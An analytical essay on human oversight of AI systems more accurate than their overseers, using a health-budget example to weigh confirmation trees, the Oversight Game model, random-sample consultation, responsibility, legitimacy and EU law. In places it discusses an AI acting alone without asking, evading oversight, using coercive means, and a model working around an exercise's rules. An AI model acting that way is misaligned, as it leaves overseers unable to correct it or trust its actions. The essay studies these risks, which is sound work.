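The health service could require more people to disagree with the AI before overruling it. When four people who are each right 70% of the time all reject the stronger AI's answer, they are right about 61% of the time. Letting the AI's answer stand unless four people in a row reject it would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.4% and would take about 1.5 human judgements per case. The improvement is small and depends heavily on the four people making independent mistakes.

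### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Errors are rarely independent. People who trained together may share a misconception, and an AI that learned from their judgements may have picked it up too.

In the extreme case, the 70%-accurate person also gets wrong every question that the 95%-accurate AI gets wrong. They then agree on 75% of cases and are right in 93.3% of those, so an answer they agree on is slightly less likely to be right than the AI's answers overall. Every disagreement is the person's mistake, so examining disagreements more closely, which was good advice when errors were independent, would find none of the AI's errors.

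Berger and colleagues model partial overlap by letting the second person and the AI sometimes copy the first person's answer. In the favourable case, the AI is right 75% of the time and the tree is right 80.5% of the time. If the second person copies the first person half the time, the tree's accuracy falls to 75.3%, and it loses nearly all its advantage over the AI. If the AI also copies the first person half the time, while staying right 75% of the time overall, the tree's accuracy falls to about 73%, which is worse than the AI alone.

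Because people's judgments overlap, an AI that makes different mistakes can still be a better second opinion than another person from the same department. When people copy each other half the time but the AI judges independently, the accuracy of a majority vote of three people falls from 78.4% to 72.1%, and the tree's lead over the vote grows slightly.

People may also fail to notice that an AI's information overlaps with their own, and so treat its agreement as new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this tendency, called correlation neglect. In the model, when the human and the AI share most of their information, a human assisted by AI is never the best arrangement. As the AI improves, the best decision-maker changes directly from the human alone to the AI alone. If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, full automation eventually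 becomes the best arrangement, however much their information overlaps.

For a health service, the most worrying overlap between officials and the AI is in their values. If both undervalue care for the dying, they will agree to neglect it, and without a disagreement, no second official will be called in.

### Results on real cases

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. People had already judged these cases individually, so the researchers could calculate what every possible pair of people would have decided with the AI.

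The tree beat a three-person majority vote on all six datasets, by margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer datasets. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, and it outperformed crowds of 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on every dataset, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than individual people. The rearrest AI was a simple statistical formula that used a defendant's age and number of previous offences.

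These results support replacing one member of a human panel with an AI, but not adding people to an AI that is already more accurate than they are, at least if accuracy is the only aim.

An organisation that wants a person to approve every decision could instead use the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

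The tree still did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, they were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgment was little better than chance.

The tree won because of what happened when the person and the AI disagreed:

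| When the AI disagreed with the person | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Second person in the tree was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their original answer whether or not the AI was right. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend and hadn't seen the AI's answer, so they confirmed its correct answers twice as often. They also confirmed more than half of its wrong answers.

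The tree is therefore more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is usually the point of oversight. Based on the table, the tree accepts about 7.8 more correct AI answers per 100 cases than advised people do, but also about 4.3 more wrong ones. The advised person is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as rejecting a correct one. Always siding with the AI would have resolved about as many disagreements correctly as the tree did.

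The tree still has two practical advantages. An organisation can save its best people for cases where the first person and the AI disagree. The least accurate third of participants did 17 percentage points better in a tree with one of the most accurate people as the second judge than with AI advice. The first person also decides every case without help, which guards against the loss of skill that the World Economic Forum article describes.

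### The AI asks and the person looks

Both people and AI could save effort by concentrating on the difficult cases. Suppose the 95% accurate AI is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of cases and 59% of the time on the rest, and can identify the difficult cases. If it hands these to a person who gets 70% of them right, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.1%. The same person lowered the AI's accuracy in the confirmation tree, where they had ten times as much work. But if the AI can't tell which cases are difficult and hands over a random tenth, accuracy falls to 92.5%.

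In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this kind of arrangement over a series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. If the AI asks and the person is overseeing, the person can keep the AI's planned action, replace it or shut the system down. In every other case, the planned action goes ahead.

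Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the AI cannot gain from asking less at the person's expense. They assume that the AI's long-run value and the person's share a common part, $\Phi$:

$$V_{\text{AI}} = \Phi + U_{\text{AI}}, \qquad V_{\text{person}} = \Phi + U_{\text{person}}.$$

Neither the AI nor the person can affect their own term, $U_{\text{AI}}$ or $U_{\text{person}}$, through their own choices. Any gain the AI gets by acting alone where it used to ask must therefore come entirely through the shared part, $\Phi$, which also benefits the person. The person could still lose through $U_{\text{person}}$. The proof rules this out with the ask-burden assumption that $U_{\text{person}}$ never falls when the AI switches from asking to acting alone, which means that people benefit from being asked only through $\Phi$, if at all.

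The assumption is reasonable for somebody who finds the AI's questions a nuisance. It may be false for a minister who thinks that elected politicians should decide on hospice closures even when the outcome would be the same. The guarantee also depends heavily on the common part, which already ties the AI's gains to the person's. If the AI's value and the person's can differ by up to $\delta$, the proof guarantees only that the person gains whenever the AI gains more than $2\delta$ by acting alone. It therefore provides little assurance about an AI whose values differ greatly from the person's.

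One way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract from this reward a large penalty for any unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The person must be able to recognise an unsafe action but doesn't need to know which safe action is best.

They tested this in a simulation where a program had learned an efficient route across a 15-by-15 grid. They declared a quarter of the open squares forbidden and, without changing the original program, added a layer that learned when to ask the overseer. The overseer could only substitute a random safe move. After training, the system avoided every forbidden square and still reached its goal, though by a longer route. The overseer was another learning program, not a person, and forbidden squares are much easier to recognise than a bad health budget. Still, the experiment shows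 that an overseer can make a more skilful system safer without knowing how to do its job.

The main weakness of the design is that overseeing has no effect unless the AI asks. An AI that is wrongly confident that closing a hospice is harmless won't ask, and even an official who is watching can't stop it. A health service could require the AI to ask before any closure, however confident it is.

People also choose badly when to intervene. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help them most. Himmelreich proposes that decision-makers commit in advance to deferring to the AI. This makes sense when the AI has a reliable record on the task. For a budget whose results take thirty years to arrive, officials could instead commit in advance to reviewing certain decisions, which would also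 keep them from relying on their sense of which cases are easy.

### Judging a random sample

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano proposes that the AI decide at random whether to consult a person. Each time it needs a human judgement, it flips a heavily biased coin, which might come up heads once in 100,000 times, and consults a person only if it lands heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts as though the person had said it.

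The real consultations give the AI something definite to predict and show whether it predicts well. Because the AI can't predict the coin flip, it can't save its best predictions for the cases people will see. The person's answer can arrive long after the decision, so they can spend hours on a choice the AI made in a second. A group could also do the job, and Christiano even imagines consulting a whole democracy.

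A health service that makes 30,000 funding decisions a year would need about 300 verdicts to be confident that its error rate is below 1%. A coin that comes up heads 1% of the time would supply them in a year. At Christiano's rate of one in 100,000, it would take 30 million decisions. Christiano points out that an AI with a good general understanding of people needs few direct observations to predict them, but officials would still need the 300 or so verdicts to check that its predictions are accurate.

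Even 300 consultations of 10 hours each would take a panel only 3,000 hours, compared with 30,000 hours if officials spent an hour on every decision. The panel also keeps meeting, which answers one objection to replacing an ethics committee entirely with predictions. Christiano expects people to need only occasional practice to keep their skills, and one person could review a few decisions a day from thousands of machines.

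The design clearly meets the cost requirement, but whether the human contribution improves outcomes depends on the question. Suppose that the panel is right 90% of the time after long discussion and that the AI predicts its yes-or-no verdicts with 98% accuracy, with independent errors. The final decisions will be right 88.4% of the time, which is much better than the 70% of a hurried official but worse than the 95% the AI would have achieved using its own judgement. Predicting what people would say therefore wastes the AI's superior knowledge when the question is about the effects of a hepatitis drug, but not when it is about the importance of a dying patient's comfort and the aim is to represent people's values.

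Christiano suggests testing whether the AI or a person under pressure is better at predicting the verdict people would reach after long thought. If the AI is better, the usual case for having a person approve each decision on the spot becomes much weaker. The AI may still make a mistake that a person would have caught, but it won't be acting on different preferences from the person's. Christiano acknowledges that the design can't contain an AI that wants to exclude people. Like other forms of oversight, it works only if the system cooperates or can't avoid it.

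The random sample fits the definition of tandem decision making less closely than the confirmation tree does, because in most cases the human judgement is only a prediction.

### People set the values

In the last design, people decide how much each outcome matters, and the AI works out how to achieve the best results by that standard. If people know their own values better than AI does, as Jain and colleagues believe, this division of labour uses each side's strength.

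Suppose a good budget needs both the right forecasts and the right weights on competing goals, meaning the weights the public would endorse after careful thought. Officials get the forecasts right 70% of the time and the weights right 90% of the time. For the AI, the figures are 95% and 60%. If errors in forecasts and weights are independent, officials working alone produce a good budget 63% of the time, and the AI working alone does so 57% of the time. If officials set the weights and the AI makes the forecasts, they produce a good budget 85.5% of the time.

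The figures are invented, but they show how people can improve the result even when the AI is much better at forecasting. Delegation is still worthwhile because officials set a few weights once a year and the AI applies them to thousands of treatments. This is the most promising design for the health budget on both tests, if officials can separate the values from the means.

### Whether a health service can separate values from means

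A small difference in values can change the whole budget. Suppose every £1 million buys either 400 months of comfort in hospices or 300 months of life through hepatitis treatment. If officials value a month of comfort at 0.7 months of life, the hospice care is worth 280 months of life, and the AI gives all the money to hepatitis treatment. If they choose 0.8, the hospice care is worth 320 months, and the AI gives all the money to hospices. Few officials could say with confidence whether 0.7 or 0.8 was right, and most would reject both budgets.

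A real budget would be less extreme, because each extra million usually does less good than the one before. But the example shows why people need to stay involved after stating their weights. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* warns against plans that look excellent by one or two objectives and terrible by most of the others, and suggests giving an AI some preference for the middle ground. Officials could similarly guarantee hospices and hepatitis treatment at least a tenth of the money each, though the size of that guarantee would be another value judgement.

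The means can also matter in themselves. The AI might find that the cheapest way to get people to take their blood-pressure tablets is to fine those who stop, or that testing prisoners for hepatitis without their consent would save the most lives. No weight on months of life or comfort rules out these methods. The survey discusses whether designers should treat ethics as a constraint on an AI's actions or as its main goal. The health service needs both, with weights to define the AI's goals and a separate list of things it must never do. Officials would probably have to extend the list whenever the AI found a method they hadn't considered.

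Choosing what to measure can also involve value judgements. If the AI measures comfort by how much pain patients report, heavy sedation will look like excellent care, although many patients would prefer some pain to being unable to talk to their families. An expert on pain scales could tell officials what the scores measure, but the officials would still have to decide whether that is what they care about.

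Forecasts therefore cannot be cleanly separated from value judgements, but a partial separation is still useful. Forecasts of how many patients will stop taking their tablets, how often a drug works and what a nurse costs contain relatively few value judgements, and they account for most of the work. For the rest, officials and the AI need to go back and forth. Officials propose weights, the AI shows the budgets that these and several alternative weights would produce, and the officials reconsider.

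Officials can legitimately revise the weights after seeing the results. Discovering that their weights would close every hospice helps them judge whether they really hold those values. But they could also keep adjusting the weights until the AI funds the cancer drug they wanted from the start. They would then be writing the budget themselves, with the AI supplying the justification, and would lose the advantage of delegating. They could guard against this by agreeing on the weights with the names of the treatments hidden, and by publicly justifying each later change with a reason that would apply equally to other treatments.

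## Reasons for human involvement other than accuracy

Keeping people involved can make decisions worse, as the hybrid confirmation tree did when the AI was much more accurate than the people. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would leave people out in such cases. But many patients would object to an AI closing their hospice even if they thought it was probably right. They might make complaints that don't depend on the AI being wrong: that nobody will answer for the closure, that they deserve to have a human take their situation seriously, or that nobody gave a machine the right to decide.

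### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility is that a person has to answer for a harmful decision made by an AI. People can reasonably expect an explanation and compensation after such a decision, and perhaps punishment if somebody was careless. An AI can offer an explanation, but it has no money to pay compensation and no career to lose. The person who answers for the decision needs enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

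That last requirement is hard to meet when the AI surpasses its overseers. An official who couldn't have recognised a bad decision doesn't deserve blame for it, and perhaps nobody else does either, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Organisations can hide the gap by blaming whoever was closest to the decision. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that overseers may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control.

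Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The charge had some basis, since the driver had been streaming a television programme. But Uber had assigned the driver to watch a system that rarely needed help, a task people do badly.

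The argument does not require a person to approve every decision. The officials who chose the AI, set its limits and kept it running can answer for those choices, just as an airline answers for a crash in which the pilot did nothing wrong. Htin also proposes making it easier to hold developers to account. If an AI caused a harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would put pressure on the people best able to make the system safer. It would do less for a bereaved family that wants someone to admit the decision was wrong, because someone would first have to establish that the decision was wrong.

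### A person who bears the moral weight

Susienka argues that handing life-changing decisions to an AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Susienka bases this argument on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. When a court sentences someone to life in prison or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person must appreciate what the decision means for the particular life it affects, endorse it and communicate it. Susienka holds that an AI can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

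The duty is strongest where a relationship already exists, such as between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. Susienka thinks the people who delegate are also worse off. Judges who have to pass sentence themselves keep considering whether the law is just, and citizens who leave such matters to an AI may stop feeling responsible for their society.

One objection is that an unbiased AI would respect everybody equally by treating everybody alike. Susienka replies that it would do so without recognising any of them. This seems right, but human decision-makers often fail to recognise people too. A clerk who refuses forty insurance claims in a morning bears very little of the moral weight of those decisions, so the argument supports only attentive human decisions.

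Susienka also objects that an AI would judge people by statistics about others, and claims that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. The latter claim is too strong, since doctors choose treatments based on trials in other people, and patients expect them to.

A doctor might take moral responsibility for an AI's decision by adopting it. But Susienka thinks that merely reporting an AI's output isn't enough, and it is unclear how anyone can endorse a recommendation they can't evaluate. If the AI has a good track record, that may make endorsement possible. A doctor could honestly tell a patient, "I can't follow its reasoning, but it has been right far more often than I have in cases like yours, and I am the one recommending this." The doctor would be taking responsibility for a judgement about the AI, and could still discuss what the treatment would mean for the patient. An official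 couldn't say something similar about how to weigh comfort against extra years of life in a thirty-year budget, because there is no record of being right about that.

Susienka concedes that delegating to an AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment in court might reasonably prefer an AI judge. Susienka still wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

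### Power that people have authorised

A health budget determines which treatments people can have, whether or not they agree with it. According to the argument from legitimacy, being good at making such decisions doesn't give anyone the right to make them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy". A brilliant economist still needs an election or an appointment before setting taxes. On this argument, the people subject to a power must authorise it and be able to contest its use, and they can't contest it properly without understanding the reasons for the decisions.

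Governments already hand power to unelected experts, notably central bankers, so a parliament could presumably authorise an AI in the same way. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why the comparison may fail. Central banks publish their minutes and justify their decisions to legislators, and politicians can replace their leaders. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can still ask questions and see for themselves whether inflation is on target. All these checks depend on somebody's ability to judge the bank's performance. If an AI is so far ahead that nobody can judge it, they all weaken together.

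Rost applies six tests to an imagined AI that far surpasses every human institution, has authority over one limited area and is at least trying to do its job. The tests cover legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or stop the AI, whether they can contest its power, whether its authority stays limited, and whether society could cope if it failed. Rost finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these, the reliance on a single AI and the tendency of its authority to grow. Its authority could grow even if the AI never misbehaved, because legislators who see it succeed in one area have good reason to give it another.

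The other two failures concern legitimacy and contesting power, and Rost thinks they call for new political theory. Existing theories assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. The philosopher Philip Pettit, for example, holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them unchecked, even if that person never does. By this standard, a perfectly kind AI would still dominate people who had no effective way to stop it. A formal right to override it would not help if they couldn't exercise that right in practice.

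The most direct reply is that good outcomes make power legitimate. Patients who live longer and suffer less may not care whether they could have understood the argument for the budget. Rost takes this defence seriously but objects that people would need an independent way to tell whether the outcomes were good. The AI might be the only one able to judge whether the measures capture what people care about. This objection is weaker for outcomes that anyone can recognise, such as surviving hepatitis, than for judging the balance between comfort and survival.

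Rost also considers whether the result is circular, since an AI defined as beyond human understanding seems bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That shows that not everything fails them, but the result for legitimacy is still largely circular, because an AI whose reasons nobody can follow fails by definition any test that requires people to follow them. Rost's better answer is that the failure exposes an assumption political theorists had never needed to state.

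The strength of the argument from legitimacy depends on whether an AI's reasoning is incomprehensible or merely opaque. Rost regards opacity as an engineering problem that better tools for inspecting AI systems could solve. If the case for the hepatitis programme consists of 40,000 small effects that people can understand one at a time, the public could contest any of them, and the argument would not rule the AI out.

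### The people who pay for a worse decision

Suppose a hospital has to make 1,000 treatment decisions, and its AI is right 95% of the time and its staff 70% of the time. The AI alone would get 950 right, while the confirmation tree would get 889 right. Using the tree so that a human takes part in every decision would give 61 more patients the wrong treatment, which would be hard to justify to them as respect for their dignity.

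This is a powerful objection, but societies accept some loss of accuracy for other goods. They let citizens elect governments without asking whether a panel of experts would choose better ones. Few people would object to a doctor's involvement if it caused one extra mistake in a million decisions. The dispute is about how much accuracy to give up and who may make that decision for whom.

When a decision affects only one competent adult, the hospital can ask whether that patient wants a doctor or the AI to make it. A patient who prefers the AI loses nothing by waiving the right to a human decision, and one who prefers a doctor can knowingly accept the extra risk. This doesn't work for a budget, because patients who want human officials to set it and patients who want the AI to set it all get the same allocation.

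Organisations can also give people roles where they reduce accuracy less. The argument from responsibility requires officials to answer for choosing and limiting the system. The argument from legitimacy requires that the public or its representatives authorise the system's mandate and values and be able to withdraw that authorisation. Neither argument requires a person to overrule the AI on the dose of a drug. The argument from dignity is more demanding because it requires a person's involvement in every case that changes somebody's life. But that person can do much of what patients want, such as listening, explaining and taking an appeal seriously, without changing a correct decision.

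### The two conditions of meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

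Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An AI that moves money out of a blood-pressure programme once patients stop taking their tablets is tracking a reason its officials care about, even if they are unaware of the decision at the time. Tracking could therefore hold even when the AI's decisions are far beyond people's ability to evaluate them, but it would be hard to confirm. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 more evidence that the internet was real, the evidence changed what the model said but mostly not what it did. Researchers could see this because they knew what it should have done. With a health budget, officials might be unable to tell whether an AI had ignored a good reason or found a better one.

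The condition that an AI's decisions track human reasons also rules out some correct decisions. An AI that acts on a moral consideration no human could ever grasp doesn't meet the condition, however good the consideration is.

Tracing an outcome to a responsible person is still partly possible when an AI's decisions far exceed human ability to evaluate them. The owner of a dangerous dog may not understand why it bites, but knows that it might and can keep it on a lead. Similarly, officials who know that their AI undervalues care for the dying, and who forbid it to close hospices, understand enough to answer for what happens to the hospices. They can't answer in the same way for a weakness that nobody had discovered. Comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a project explain it to outside examiners, could show how much they understand. When an outcome depends on something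 they don't understand, tracing leads only to people who decided to take a risk. That decision may be enough to justify blaming them, but it doesn't mean they controlled the outcome.

### Handing over a moral choice to feel less responsible

The overseer may not want the responsibility. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real choice between two charities. The default was a $5 donation to buy a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative was a $7 donation to provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, one group could delegate the decision to another participant, and the other group could delegate it to an AI. The researchers carried out one decision in ten.

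Among 800 participants in the first experiment, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In a second experiment, with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier research had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, but participants in those studies mostly judged hypothetical cases as outsiders. People seem to mind less when the machine makes a hard choice they would otherwise have to make themselves.

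In the second experiment, some decisions were hypothetical. Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI (29.7%, compared with 25.9%) and less willing to delegate to a person (15.9%, compared with 20.7%). Participants also rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a five-point scale. Those who could delegate to an AI gave it 2.81 when the consequences were real and 2.63 when they weren't. Those who could delegate only to a person gave AI 2.47 either way. Hüholt and Szech assigned people to these groups at random, so differences in their prior opinions probably don't explain the gap. It looks as though some participants formed a higher opinion of AI when this gave them an excuse to use it, although the effect was small.

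People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and by another quarter point if they delegated to an AI. This evidence is weaker because people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

When the first group explained their choices, 44% of those who had delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who had delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. Participants had no information about how good the AI was. It was a neural network trained to reproduce the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it was not designed to make better decisions than they did.

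*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Stephan Tontrup and Christopher Sprigman, describes an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. People with a more generous disposition used ChatGPT more, so the difference was not due to selfish people being more likely to choose it. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that using the AI made selfishness feel less wrong, even though it only delivered the money.

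In all these experiments, most participants made the decision themselves, and deciding on small donations is very different from deciding on a health budget. But a large evaluation gap makes flattering beliefs about an AI harder to disprove, and a minister who wants to close a hospice and avoid the blame has a strong motive to believe that the AI knows best.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an AI's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse what it does. They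 also find that although developers must specify oversight measures, the Act doesn't clearly oblige the organisations that use the system to carry them out. The main oversight duty of those organisations is to appoint competent people with the training and authority to act.

These rules don't apply yet. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) gives their original start date as 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the summer. According to the European Commission, the new date is 2 December 2027 for areas that include education, employment and border control. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, Gardhouse and colleagues give 2 August 2028.

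Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

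The Commission has proposed loosening this rule. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon what is now a general ban. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected on similar grounds. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise between member states that appeared to drop the change. In mid-2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described this part of the reforms as still in the legislative process, so the existing rule still applied.

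Both laws mostly concern decisions about individuals. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether someone is eligible for healthcare, but not dividing a budget among treatments. The laws might therefore require human oversight of an AI that refuses one patient a cancer drug, but not of an AI that withdraws the drug from everyone.

### A duty met only in form

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, describes twelve mistaken assumptions behind rules requiring human oversight. Among them are that overseers have the authority to intervene, know what their job is, have suitable tools and want to protect the people affected.

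In Poland, for example, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Employment advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more demands. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They followed a biased AI as readily as one designed to reduce bias, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

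Better management could fix most of these failures, but it would not enable people to check a system that does the job better than they do. Lisanne Bainbridge, in a passage the EDPS quotes, called such checking "an impossible task".

A hospital could satisfy nearly every item in Article 14 and still leave its radiologist unable to tell whether an AI is right. Suppose it uses an AI that finds tumours from patterns in scans that no human eye can detect, a case Htin discusses. The radiologist has completed a course on the system's known weaknesses and on automation bias, knows that "87%" means the estimated chance of a tumour, and has full authority to override the AI or switch it off. The AI reports 87%, but the radiologist sees nothing on the scan. Either the AI is wrong or it has found something invisible, and nothing in the radiologist's training helps to tell which.

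A strict court might decide this isn't effective oversight. But Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for a lenient reading. Article 22 has a similar weakness, because an organisation can argue that a decision isn't "solely" automated if somebody clicked to approve it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

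Htin assesses blame in such cases with the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If no check by the radiologist could have caught the error, the radiologist neglected no worthwhile precaution. The hospital and the developer did have one, because they could compare the AI's past reports with later biopsies. A rule that reflected this would require them to make that comparison and would no longer treat the radiologist's signature as a safeguard. The radiologist might still be involved in order to talk to the patient.

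The European Data Protection Supervisor defines oversight as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. By this standard, a person who explains a decision and takes responsibility for it without changing it isn't providing meaningful oversight. The definition is a sensible way to stop organisations passing off a signature as a check, but it covers only one reason for involving a person.

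### Control ahead of finishing the task

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The 37-page document is about keeping people in control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The code requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

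A model that followed this code would have stopped when its hacking exercise turned out to have no permitted solution. It would also sometimes stop when carrying on would have been better for everyone. For example, if an outdated spending rule barred a health service's AI from buying vaccines during an epidemic, the AI would have to wait until a person changed the rule.

Two reasons can justify keeping humans involved even when this makes decisions less accurate. One is caution, because nobody can yet verify that an AI's values are good. The other is legitimacy, because people have a right to decide even when an AI would decide better. In practice, both reasons support the same rules for now. If researchers found a reliable way to verify an AI's values, only the argument from legitimacy would remain.

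Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the company's draft code of conduct a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The comparison is a little generous, because a democratic constitution draws its authority from the people it governs, whereas this code comes from a company. The public can comment on the draft, but Microsoft makes the decision. "Human control" can also mean control by whichever customer is using the model. If that customer is a health service, for example, a hospice patient gains little from the AI's perfect obedience when patients have no say over the service.

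Microsoft, Susienka and Rost would each give people a different kind of power. Microsoft's draft protects the power to stop an AI, which is valuable, but people would still need to know when to use it. Susienka wants people to make some decisions themselves, and accepts that the drawbacks may sometimes be too great. Rost suggests that any workable scheme would need several AIs to check one another, and would have to limit their authority to areas where people can judge the results. An AI could then decide which supplier delivers bandages most cheaply, but not how much a dying patient's comfort is worth.
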